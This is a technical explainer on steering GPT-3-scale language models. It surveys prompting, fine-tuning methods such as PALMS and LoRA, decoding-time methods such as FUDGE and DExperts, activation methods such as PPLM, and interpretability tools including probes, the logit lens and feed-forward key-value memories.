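# Understanding GPT-3-scale language models in order to control what they write

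## What would it mean to control a language model by understanding it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After training on a vast collection of human writing, it can produce legal contracts, love letters, recipes and football reports. Controlling such a model means getting it to write in a chosen manner or on a chosen subject. Anyone can try this by telling the model what they want. A less obvious method, which some researchers hoped to use in 2021, is to find out how the model represents a property such as formality and then change that representation directly.

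GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, made controlling what language models write a practical problem. It could write on almost any subject in almost any style, often well enough to pass for a person. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed about 80 people in the United States short news articles, some by GPT-3 and some by journalists. The readers correctly judged which were which 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A similar group was right 86% of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model.

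To get those articles, though, the team had to place three earlier news articles ahead of the new headline. When they gave GPT-3 only a plausible first sentence for a news story, it often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, with replies and follow-up tweets. So the model could already write news, and the difficulty was getting it to do so. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) similarly argues that examples in a prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) often serve to locate a task the model has already learned.

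Users controlled GPT-3 mainly by trying one prompt after another, and nobody could say how it represented the properties they were asking for. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, December 2021) was an early attempt to reverse-engineer models of this type. The researchers studied toy models with at most two layers. GPT-3 has 96, and they wrote that fully reverse-engineering models like it was still a very long way off.

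### How GPT-3 computes the next word

Understanding how to control a language model requires distinguishing its parameters from its activations. Parameters, or weights, are numbers set by training that stay the same for every text the model processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. GPT-3 uses the same 175 billion parameters to process a shopping list and a sonnet, but it computes different activations for each.

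GPT-3 is a transformer. This design dates from 2017 and is still the dominant one behind AI assistants, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. Suppose the model has to continue the text "train's late, can't make". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word, and the model can take in 2,048 tokens at once. The model looks up the last token, "make", in a table called the embedding and finds its vector, a list of 12,288 numbers.

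That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Call it h. Each of the 96 layers makes two additions to it in turn, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 parallel attention heads, and each head computes three vectors of 128 numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update "make", a head multiplies the query at "make" by the key at each token up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each total by the square root of 128 and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, and multiplies the average by another matrix to get an update of 12,288 numbers. One head might draw heavily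 on "can't", another on "late". Elhage and colleagues stress that a head computes which tokens to draw on separately from what to copy from them.

The feed-forward layer then works on each position alone:

FeedForward(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the 12,288 numbers into 49,152. The function σ lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to near zero, and W₂ brings the result back down to 12,288 (b₁ and b₂ are constants also learned in training). Each of the 49,152 hidden units is a neuron, with one activation value at each token, so GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons. *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters* estimates that the feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the model's parameters, and points out how much an analysis of attention alone must miss. Elhage and colleagues had left these layers out of their toy models, and they called this a major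 weakness of their work.

After the last layer, the vector at "make" has to contain everything the model will use to choose the next token. Another matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities, a step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out along with the rest of the design:

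pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software draws a token from these probabilities, perhaps "it" or "lunch", adds that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Small choices therefore accumulate, because each chosen word, such as a stiff one like "regret", becomes part of the text that the model continues.

Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Such a model would make the same predictions after the word "make" in a text message as in a contract. Anything GPT-3 does to keep to a style of writing, beyond what can be inferred from the last token, must therefore come from its 96 layers, which add to the residual stream.

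Two properties of that stream matter for intervening in it. First, information that one layer adds stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them removes it. Second, the individual positions in the vector have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. So there is little reason to expect the 5,000th of the 12,288 numbers to represent formality. The stream is also crowded, since the neurons that read from it and write to it outnumber its dimensions by 384 to one. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning vectors in this space along which a property of the text might vary.

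### Style, subject and register

People who ask a model to change "the style" of a text can mean its subject, its register or its style in a narrower sense. The subject is what the text is about. The linguists Biber and Conrad distinguish the other two in *Register, Genre, and Style*. A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, and its typical features serve a purpose there. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other, while news reports have few of these because the reporter is not addressing anybody in particular. Style reflects aesthetic preference. It is the characteristic manner of an author or a period, and it can vary while the subject and the situation stay the same.

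A short message to a friend shows all three.

| What changes | The message |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | train's late, can't make lunch, sorry! |
| Subject | oven's dead, can't bake the cake, sorry! |
| Register | I regret that I cannot attend the lunch, as my train is running late. |
| Style | train's late – lunch – can't make it – sorry! |

The second message is about baking, but it is still a quick, clipped apology to a friend. The third keeps the original subject but is formal enough to send to a client. The fourth is to the same friend about the same train, but it uses dashes in a way that recalls Emily Dickinson, which reflects the writer's taste rather than the situation.

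The third message also shows why register is awkward to control word by word. One change of situation has removed the contraction and the exclamation mark, introduced "I" and "my", and moved the excuse to the end. Biber and Conrad point out that very few registers have words or grammar unique to them. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, for example, but conversation uses more pronouns and fewer nouns. A control for register would have to shift many such frequencies together over the length of a text. It would also have to determine how fine a distinction the user wants, since academic prose, medical research articles and the methods sections of those articles are all registers.

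In real writing the three properties are much less separate than in the table. Contracts are formal and tend to be about property and money, so the register and the subject occur together in the contracts a model learns from. Even a modest request to change one property can change another. When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to correct the grammar of a clumsy sentence about renting a house "cheap", the corrected version left out "cheap", which altered the meaning. In the questions that follow, targeted control means changing one property while leaving the others unchanged.

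### Four places to intervene

Someone who wants the formal note instead of the text message can act on GPT-3's computation at four places.

The first way to control what a model writes is through its prompt. A user who wants a formal letter might describe the recipient or put a few formal letters before the request. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples of a task this way, as many as would fit, without changing any of its weights. The added text does change the model's activations, but the user can't choose which ones change or by how much.

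A program can also intervene at the other end of the computation, by changing the scores that determine the next-token probabilities before it draws a token. For example, it can lower the scores of "sorry" and the exclamation mark and raise the score of "regret". Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by about 7.4. This method requires no knowledge of how the model's 96 layers produced the scores.

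Third, developers can change the parameters by training the model further on chosen data, a process called fine-tuning, so that formal letters become more probable. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task, and they left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work.

That leaves the activations. While the model is running, a program can reach into the residual stream at some layer and add a vector to it:

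h ← h + αv

Here v is a direction that researchers have linked to a concept, such as formality, and the number α sets how strongly to push. A negative α pushes the other way. If the program adds v after the last layer, the effect is much like altering the scores by hand, because each token's score shifts by an amount that does not depend on the text, if we ignore the rescaling. Adding v earlier is attractive because the remaining layers compute with the altered vector, so the effect can vary from one sentence to the next. A shift towards formality in the middle of the network could, if the later layers use it as hoped, remove a contraction in one place and introduce a full sentence in another.

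Choosing v is the part that requires understanding. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and a feature as the model's internal representation of a concept. To count as a feature, a representation's activation must predict that the concept is present, and changing that activation must change what the model does. Finding a direction along which activations are larger in formal texts shows only that the first condition is met. They warn that even a direction that meets both conditions may be just one of several ways the model represents the concept, and that some features may not be straight directions.

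The two main alternatives are parameter-level adjustment and concept steering. Parameter-level adjustment means changing a model's behaviour by changing its weights, usually by training it on examples of the desired writing. The new weights then apply to every text the model processes. Concept steering means changing behaviour by strengthening or weakening an internal representation of a concept that researchers have identified. The usual technique is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

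People were discussing the idea of working on the activations soon after GPT-3 appeared. In a 2020 online discussion of the model, one participant wondered how long people would keep programming it through prompts, and quoted Nick Cammarata, who then worked at OpenAI on understanding neural networks. Cammarata thought that people should be programming these models "by manipulating the hidden layers", the layers between input and output, and that prompts were "a stand-in until we can".

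The participant who quoted him guessed that within the next year OpenAI would find a much better way to interface with what GPT-3 had learned. Another expected a range of tools between prompts and fine-tuning, such as a second model that would convert a request like "less flights of fancy please" into a better prompt or a set of activations for the main model. One person objected that the work of setting the hidden layers directly would have to start afresh with every new model, but agreed that OpenAI would probably come up with some tricks over the next year or so.

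## How could writing be controlled in 2021 without looking inside the model?

Methods that change the prompt, the weights or the next-token scores do not require knowing how GPT-3 represents a property such as formality. Researchers had been developing such methods for years, mostly on smaller models. *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020) found "no unifying theme" in this work and proposed grouping the methods by which of five parts of the generation process they modify.

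### Finding the right prompt

OpenAI let the first testers use GPT-3 in June 2020 but gave them no way to train it. One tester had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on poetry, and had to read 50 to 100 of its poems to find one worth keeping. With a good prompt, the same tester needed to read only three to five poems from GPT-3.

The tester advised imagining that a person had already written the desired text and asking how it would begin. To get a simple summary, for example, one could introduce a difficult passage with "My second grader asked me what this passage means". This implies short words and short sentences without mentioning them, because an adult answering a second grader would normally use both.

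Reynolds and McDonell developed this kind of advice into something closer to a method. They point out that GPT-3's predictions cover all the ways anybody might continue a text, so a good prompt has to rule out the continuations the user doesn't want. If the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, GPT-3 often adds a second French sentence, because nothing in the prompt shows that the passage is over. Adding the label "English:" as the last line leaves little to write except a translation.

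Reynolds and McDonell also recommend proxies, which are familiar people or situations that stand for many properties at once. Suppose a user wants thorough, simple explanations from a partner who points out mistakes. Listing those demands might produce a comic dialogue in which GPT-3 keeps telling the user they are wrong. Reynolds and McDonell would instead present the text as a conversation between a student and a teacher. Naming a situation should shift many features of the language together, so a proxy makes sense for controlling register. But it also brings in whatever else the model associates with teachers.

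Their one experiment tested two of the smaller GPT-3 models on translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. With the labels "French:" and "English:" but no examples, the larger model scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 when given ten examples in the format Brown and colleagues had used. The smaller model did slightly better with the ten examples, scoring 25.1 compared with 23.5 for the labels alone. Adding one example to the labels lowered the larger model's score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as the start of a story and carry its content over. Someone who shows GPT-3 a formal letter about rent and wants one about a wedding would have the same problem.

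People writing prompts also can't tell when to stop trying. The 2020 tester insisted that a bad result showed only that one prompt had failed, since another might have worked.

### Training the model to be controllable

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built the controls in from the start. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, and put a code at the start of each passage to show where it came from, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Legal. The model learns the probability of a text x given its code c:

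p(x | c) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

The code is therefore part of the context for every token. The model continued the opening "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do" under the code Relationships, and with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" under Legal. Users could also combine codes. For example, Reviews with a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Even an invented web address worked as a code. An address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced Bush and Blair when dated 2007, and Obama and Cameron when dated 2014.

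These codes are easy to use, but each one stands for everything that the texts from its source have in common. The Legal code changed what the neighbour was doing as well as the kind of text, and there was no code for formality alone. Anyone who wanted a new code had to add it before training, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

Fine-tuning turned out to need far less data than the thousands of examples that Brown and colleagues had thought typical. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes how researchers at OpenAI changed how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects. They first set down positions, such as that beauty is subjective. Then they wrote 80 questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", and hired a professional writer to help answer each in 40 to 340 words. They fine-tuned GPT-3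 models of eight sizes on these answers, going through the set only twice.

Human raters scored answers to 40 new questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the positions, without knowing which model had written each answer. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher in every category, and the largest models improved most. Only six of the 40 questions resembled any in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its original training data. If so, fine-tuning on the 80 answers mostly selected a way of writing that GPT-3 already had.

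They also fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets of books and Wikipedia, chosen without regard to the positions. These models' writing was less toxic than the original's but more toxic than that of the models trained on the 80 answers, so training on good prose explains part of the effect. Fine-tuning had little effect on general abilities, with most test scores within 1% of the original model's. But when the team collected the words that models most often used to describe groups of people, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" in the largest original model to "Heterosexual" in the fine-tuned one, a change with no obvious connection to any position the team had set down.

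Full fine-tuning has a practical drawback too, because every new purpose produces another 350-gigabyte copy of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid this by freezing each original weight matrix W₀ and learning only a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, can be very small. Take the matrix that computes the queries in one of GPT-3's layers, which has 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million weights. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they have 24,576 numbers. Hu and colleagues corrected the query and value matrices in all 96 layers:

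2 × 96 × 24,576 ≈ 4.7 million trained parameters

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, so the model runs as fast as before. At rank 4, a correction takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions of GPT-3 would need 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

LoRA trained 4.7 million parameters and got 73.4% of database queries right, compared with 73.8% for training all 175 billion. It did better than full fine-tuning at judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% to 89.5%) and at summarizing chats. None of these tasks measures style, so the experiments don't show how large a correction a new register needs. Hu and colleagues warn that a small rank will not suffice for every task, such as one in a language the model was not trained on.

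Another approach leaves the weights alone and trains the prompt. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, start from the observation that putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" likely, and look for a context that would do the same for a whole task. The context they use consists of invented tokens, placed before the real text. If hᵢ stands for the activations of all layers at position i, and zᵢ for the token there, then

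hᵢ = P[i] at the invented tokens

hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₁ … hᵢ₋₁) everywhere else

Training adjusts P, a table of numbers, and leaves the model, LM, frozen. On GPT-2, training a table 0.1% the size of the model worked about as well as full fine-tuning for turning lists of facts, such as details about restaurants, into sentences. On news summaries with BART, the method scored 35.05 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, while full fine-tuning scored 37.25.

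Prompt tuning is a simpler version that learns only the vectors entering the first layer. Hu and colleagues tried a method of this kind on GPT-3, and it got 63.1% of the database queries right. Learning the activations at every layer raised that to 70.1%. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey, notes that such learned prompts need not match the vectors of any real words. So prefix-tuning sets hidden activations directly, as Cammarata had hoped people would, but nobody can interpret the activations it learns.

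### Changing the odds of the next word

The third family works on the scores that come out of the model. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use formality to explain their method. Let a be the property that the finished text is formal. By Bayes' rule,

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) × P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The language model gives the probability of each candidate for the next word. A small classifier takes the text so far plus a candidate and estimates the probability that the whole text will be formal. The program multiplies the two probabilities for the 200 most likely candidates, which might make "prefer" more likely than "want", and then samples a word.

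Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on unfinished texts, which helps with properties that take planning. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE managed this 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for plain GPT-2. The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, so it is only a rough measure. One of FUDGE's successful lines has the right rhyme and metre but not Shakespeare's style. It follows a line ending in "I fear" and reads "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear."

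*GeDi* (2020) presents a related method that uses a smaller language model with codes like CTRL's as the classifier. The program compares how probable each next word is under the desired code and under its opposite.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, drop the classifier and combine the scores of three language models directly. The base model produces scores z for the next token. A second model, the expert, has had fine-tuning on text with the desired property and produces scores z⁺. A third, the anti-expert, has had fine-tuning on text with the opposite property and produces z⁻. The program then draws the next token from

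softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This is the same as multiplying the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. If a formal expert gives "regret" three times the probability that an informal anti-expert does, and α is 2, the probability of "regret" rises ninefold relative to any word to which the two give equal probability. To keep the text sensible, the program first discards every token to which the base model gives a low probability.

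Subtracting the anti-expert doubles the push and should also reduce unwanted changes of subject. When Liu and colleagues generated text using only a positive expert, fine-tuned on favourable film reviews, it tended to turn every text towards films. An anti-expert fine-tuned on unfavourable film reviews has the same tendency, so most of it should cancel in z⁺ − z⁻. Of the methods from this period, this one comes closest to separating a property from the subject matter it usually appears with.

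The main test of DExperts was on toxicity. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings, and an automatic detector scored them for toxicity. GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings, compared with 13% with DExperts and 22% with GeDi. DExperts could match GeDi with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning.

DExperts also worked on a GPT-3 model whose weights Liu and colleagues could not see. OpenAI's service revealed only the 100 most probable next tokens, so they adjusted the probabilities of those. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%. This shows that the method works through a public service, but the model was Ada, one of the smallest in the GPT-3 family, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the full 175-billion-parameter model.

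Control over sentiment was less complete. After neutral openings, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%, but after openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, it reached only 36%. The team also tried rewriting existing sentences, but could not change one property without changing others. When they made "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" more negative, the new sentence kept the love of cats but replaced the yarn with rotten cereal. A complaint about good food and very rude staff became "A very nice restaurant" when they made it more positive.

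### Moving activations without knowing what they represent

One method from before GPT-3 does reach inside the model. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change GPT-2's activations while it writes, a technique known as PPLM. Before each new token, the program takes the keys and values that the attention heads have stored for the earlier tokens. Call them H. It then asks a separate attribute model how probable it is that the text has property a, and computes the gradient of the answer, meaning how a small change in each stored number would raise or lower that probability. It moves the numbers in the direction that raises it:

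ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here α sets the size of the step, and γ sets how much to even out steps of different lengths. The program repeats the step 3 to 10 times, penalizing predictions that move too far from the original ones, and then draws the token. The attribute model can be very simple. For topics it was a list of words, such as scientific terms, and for sentiment it was a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute that took GPT-2's activations as input.

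Human judges found 47% of PPLM's passages to be on the desired topic, compared with 11% of plain GPT-2's. Fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.60 to 3.39. Controlling sentiment reduced fluency more, from 3.54 to 2.79, while accuracy rose from 19% to 40%. Generating several passages and keeping the best raised sentiment accuracy to 74%.

Raising the probability of the listed words also produced related words not on the list, such as "philosophers" in a passage about science. Dathathri and colleagues take this as a sign that shifting activations works better than reweighting the output, and their own reweighting baseline did worse. But in a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, PPLM hardly reduced toxicity, while DExperts, which changes only the output, reduced it more than any other method. So the earlier baseline was probably a weak example of reweighting.

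PPLM is a borderline case between controlling a model from outside and controlling it by understanding it. It changes the model's activations, but it recalculates the gradient for each token, and the gradient only shows which changes would help meet the request at that point in that text. PPLM never finds a direction that one could label as positive sentiment. When Dathathri and colleagues gave it the opening "The chicken" and asked for something negative, it wrote about chickenpox and a bad flu season. A description of a bad meal would have met the request just as well and stayed on the subject of chicken.

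### What the methods needed

| Method | Access to the model | Data for a new property | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text in, text out | None, or a few examples | None beyond a longer prompt |
| CTRL | Trains its own model | Text sorted by source | Two weeks on 256 cores |
| PALMS | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | 80 written answers | Two passes over the answers |
| LoRA | Weights | Examples of the task | Under a third of the memory of full fine-tuning |
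| Prefix-tuning | Weights | 22,000 examples or more in the main tests | A little less than full fine-tuning |
| FUDGE | Scores of likely next tokens | Labelled texts | A small classifier at every token |
| DExperts | Scores of likely next tokens | From about 650 comments | Two extra models at every token |
| PPLM | Weights and activations | A word list or labelled texts | 3 to 10 gradient steps at every token |

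For GPT-3, the second column mattered most. People outside OpenAI did not have the weights, so they could not use LoRA, prefix-tuning or PPLM on it. They could write prompts, adjust the probabilities of the top 100 tokens and, by mid-2021, send examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

DExperts and PPLM let the user set the strength of the effect with a number, whereas Keskar and colleagues' codes are either present or absent. A stronger effect makes the text less fluent. Researchers usually measure the loss of fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. In the toxicity test, DExperts raised perplexity from 25 to 32 and GeDi raised it to 60, although human judges rated DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2. Perplexity is a crude measure when style matters, because unusual writing also raises it. In Yang and Klein's couplet test, it was 71 for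 FUDGE and 334 for Shakespeare.

These methods reveal only a limited amount about the changes they make. DExperts reveals the most, since one can list exactly which words became more or less likely at each step, but that list doesn't explain how the base model works. With PALMS and LoRA, the developer has a set of changed weights and has to find the side effects by testing. Hu and colleagues examined their LoRA corrections and found that those of rank 8 and rank 64 shared one main direction, but they did not identify what it represented.

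### Asking became enough

The method that became standard was instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. GPT-3 had learned to continue texts, so it could respond to a request for a letter with more requests. OpenAI applied instruction tuning to GPT-3 in early 2022 and added a second stage, in which people ranked the model's responses and further training made the preferred kinds more likely. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of GPT-3's values, mentions this approach and criticizes PALMS for the labour, time and money it requires. People must write and judge new answers for each set of values with PALMS, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests in general. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people usually controlled what a model wrote by asking it for what they wanted.

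Requests can control much of what a model writes, but models keep some stylistic habits even when the prompt includes 500 words in the right register. Reinhart and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave six models 500 words of human writing and told them to write the next 500. They then counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by Biber. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "she left, slamming the door") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Using such features, a classifier could tell which of the six models, or a person, had written a text 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

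Some drift is normal, since even two passages by the same person differ. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) proposes comparing the gap between model and human writing with the usual gap between consecutive passages of human writing. Differences in vocabulary have persisted since the models of 2024. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people still use more varied words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its collection of model writing and 870 times in its collection of human writing.

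Asking a model for a particular person's style does not remove the habits either. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (2026) had six models imitate the writers of individual reviews and plotted the results by similarity. Each model's imitations formed a separate cluster. Plots of this type can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the clusters are better evidence that the habits exist than of how strong they are.

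The hardest thing to ask of a model is to leave most of a text unchanged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote themselves with essays written using a model, and finds that the latter had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and a third more adjectives. They drew less on personal experience and were more impersonal and academic. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, while models asked to make only minimal edits cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and added 40 to 87% more adjectives.

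## What ways of looking inside a large model were available in 2021?

By the end of 2021, researchers had several methods for studying what a language model computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. These methods all require access to the model's weights or activations, so researchers developed them mainly on models that anyone could download, such as GPT-2 and BERT. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of a gap. The version used in most of these studies has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it is far smaller than GPT-3.

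### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property of the text from a model's activations. To look for formality, for example, they could collect sentences that people had labelled formal or informal, run each one through the model and save the vector h from one layer. They would then train a classifier on these vectors and leave the model itself unchanged:

P(formal | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

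Training sets the vector w and the number b. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the layer must contain some information about formality. The vector w also gives a direction along which formal and informal sentences differ. By 2021, researchers had used probes to read parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of name from BERT.

It is less clear what a good score means. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the difficulties. Probes can do fairly well even on a model with random weights, so a score means little without something to compare it with. A probe may also memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving the words random labels, training the probe again and subtracting:

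selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Simple linear probes like the one above tended to pass this check, while more complex ones often had high accuracy but low selectivity. But the check is designed for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. It would be similarly unclear how to apply it to register.

Even a sound probe can find information that the model never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. If w has length 1, one can remove everything that lies along it:

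h ← h − (w · h)w

Other directions may still reveal the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT got about 94% of words right, which is high because its input included the word it had to reproduce.

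| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases started with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from BERT did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech reduced BERT's correct answers by a third. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much the removal harmed BERT. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

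A formality probe would therefore need a test of this kind before anyone used its direction to control writing. The probe would also have to avoid picking up subject matter. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, show how closely formality and subject matter can be mixed. They took 10,000 sentences from film subtitles, European Union law, medical documents, translations of the Koran and software manuals, averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over each sentence, and sorted the averages into five clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the sources for 88% of sentences. For GPT-2, the figure was 70% when they first reduced the vectors to their main dimensions and 38% when they did not.

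Clustering mistakenly put a line from a film about a virus in the medical cluster because of its subject. It also put 372 sentences from other sources in the subtitles cluster because they resembled conversation. Of these, 61% had a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. So the models' activations clearly reflect both subject and register, but neither clustering nor a probe trained on such sources would separate the two.

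Later work, such as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), weakened the case for removing concepts with probes. In 2026 probes are still a common way to check whether a model's activations contain particular information, and they require little compute.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher took the unembedding, which GPT-2 uses to turn its last vector into token scores, and applied it to the vectors from earlier layers. This technique is called the logit lens. If h is the vector after some layer and U is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

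p = softmax(U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers. There is no training involved and no need to decide in advance what to look for.

The researcher ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", which would make the biology term "autoreceptor". Later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or simple predictions, and the predictions then moved gradually towards the final one, often getting close well before the last layer.

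Some of the early guesses were the wrong word but had the right part of speech or register. This suggests that GPT-2 sometimes narrows down the kind of word before it finds the word. But the lens only shows information that already affects the next token. Suppose a middle layer records that a letter is formal, and later layers use this only when choosing between "can't" and "cannot". At every other position, the lens might not show it. Something similar happened in the researcher's own tests when GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a text. The word became the top guess only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of it.

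The logit lens also depends on the layers representing tokens in a similar way. Each layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, which encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two openly available models, and proposes a version that trains a correction for each layer. The logit lens is still a standard tool. Northeastern University teaches it in *Week 1* of a course on how models work, and researchers were developing new variants in 2026, such as the Jacobian lens.

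### Feed-forward layers as memories

Early research on transformers concentrated on attention and largely neglected the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. One can write the output of such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

FeedForward(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + b₂

mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h + bᵢ)

This is the same computation as before, with the matrices split into vectors. The key kᵢ is a row of the first matrix and determines which inputs activate neuron i. The value vᵢ is a column of the second matrix and is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues suggested that a key detects a pattern in the text and its value makes suitable next words more likely.

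"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 passages in the training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the same word. In layers 10 to 16 more of them concerned meaning.

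| Layer | What the passages had in common |
|---|---|
| 1 | They end with "substitutes" |
| 6 | They are about the military and end with "base" or "bases" |
| 10 | Something is part of something else |
| 13 | They end partway through a range of times |
| 16 | They are about television shows |

The evidence about the values was weaker. The team converted each neuron's value into token scores, as the logit lens does, and compared the top token with the word that actually followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the large majority of neurons still showed no such simple role. One neuron that did fit the account, in layer 15, has a value that favours "each", and 68% of its top 50 passages continued with that word, including one about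 bees and wasps that resemble "each" other.

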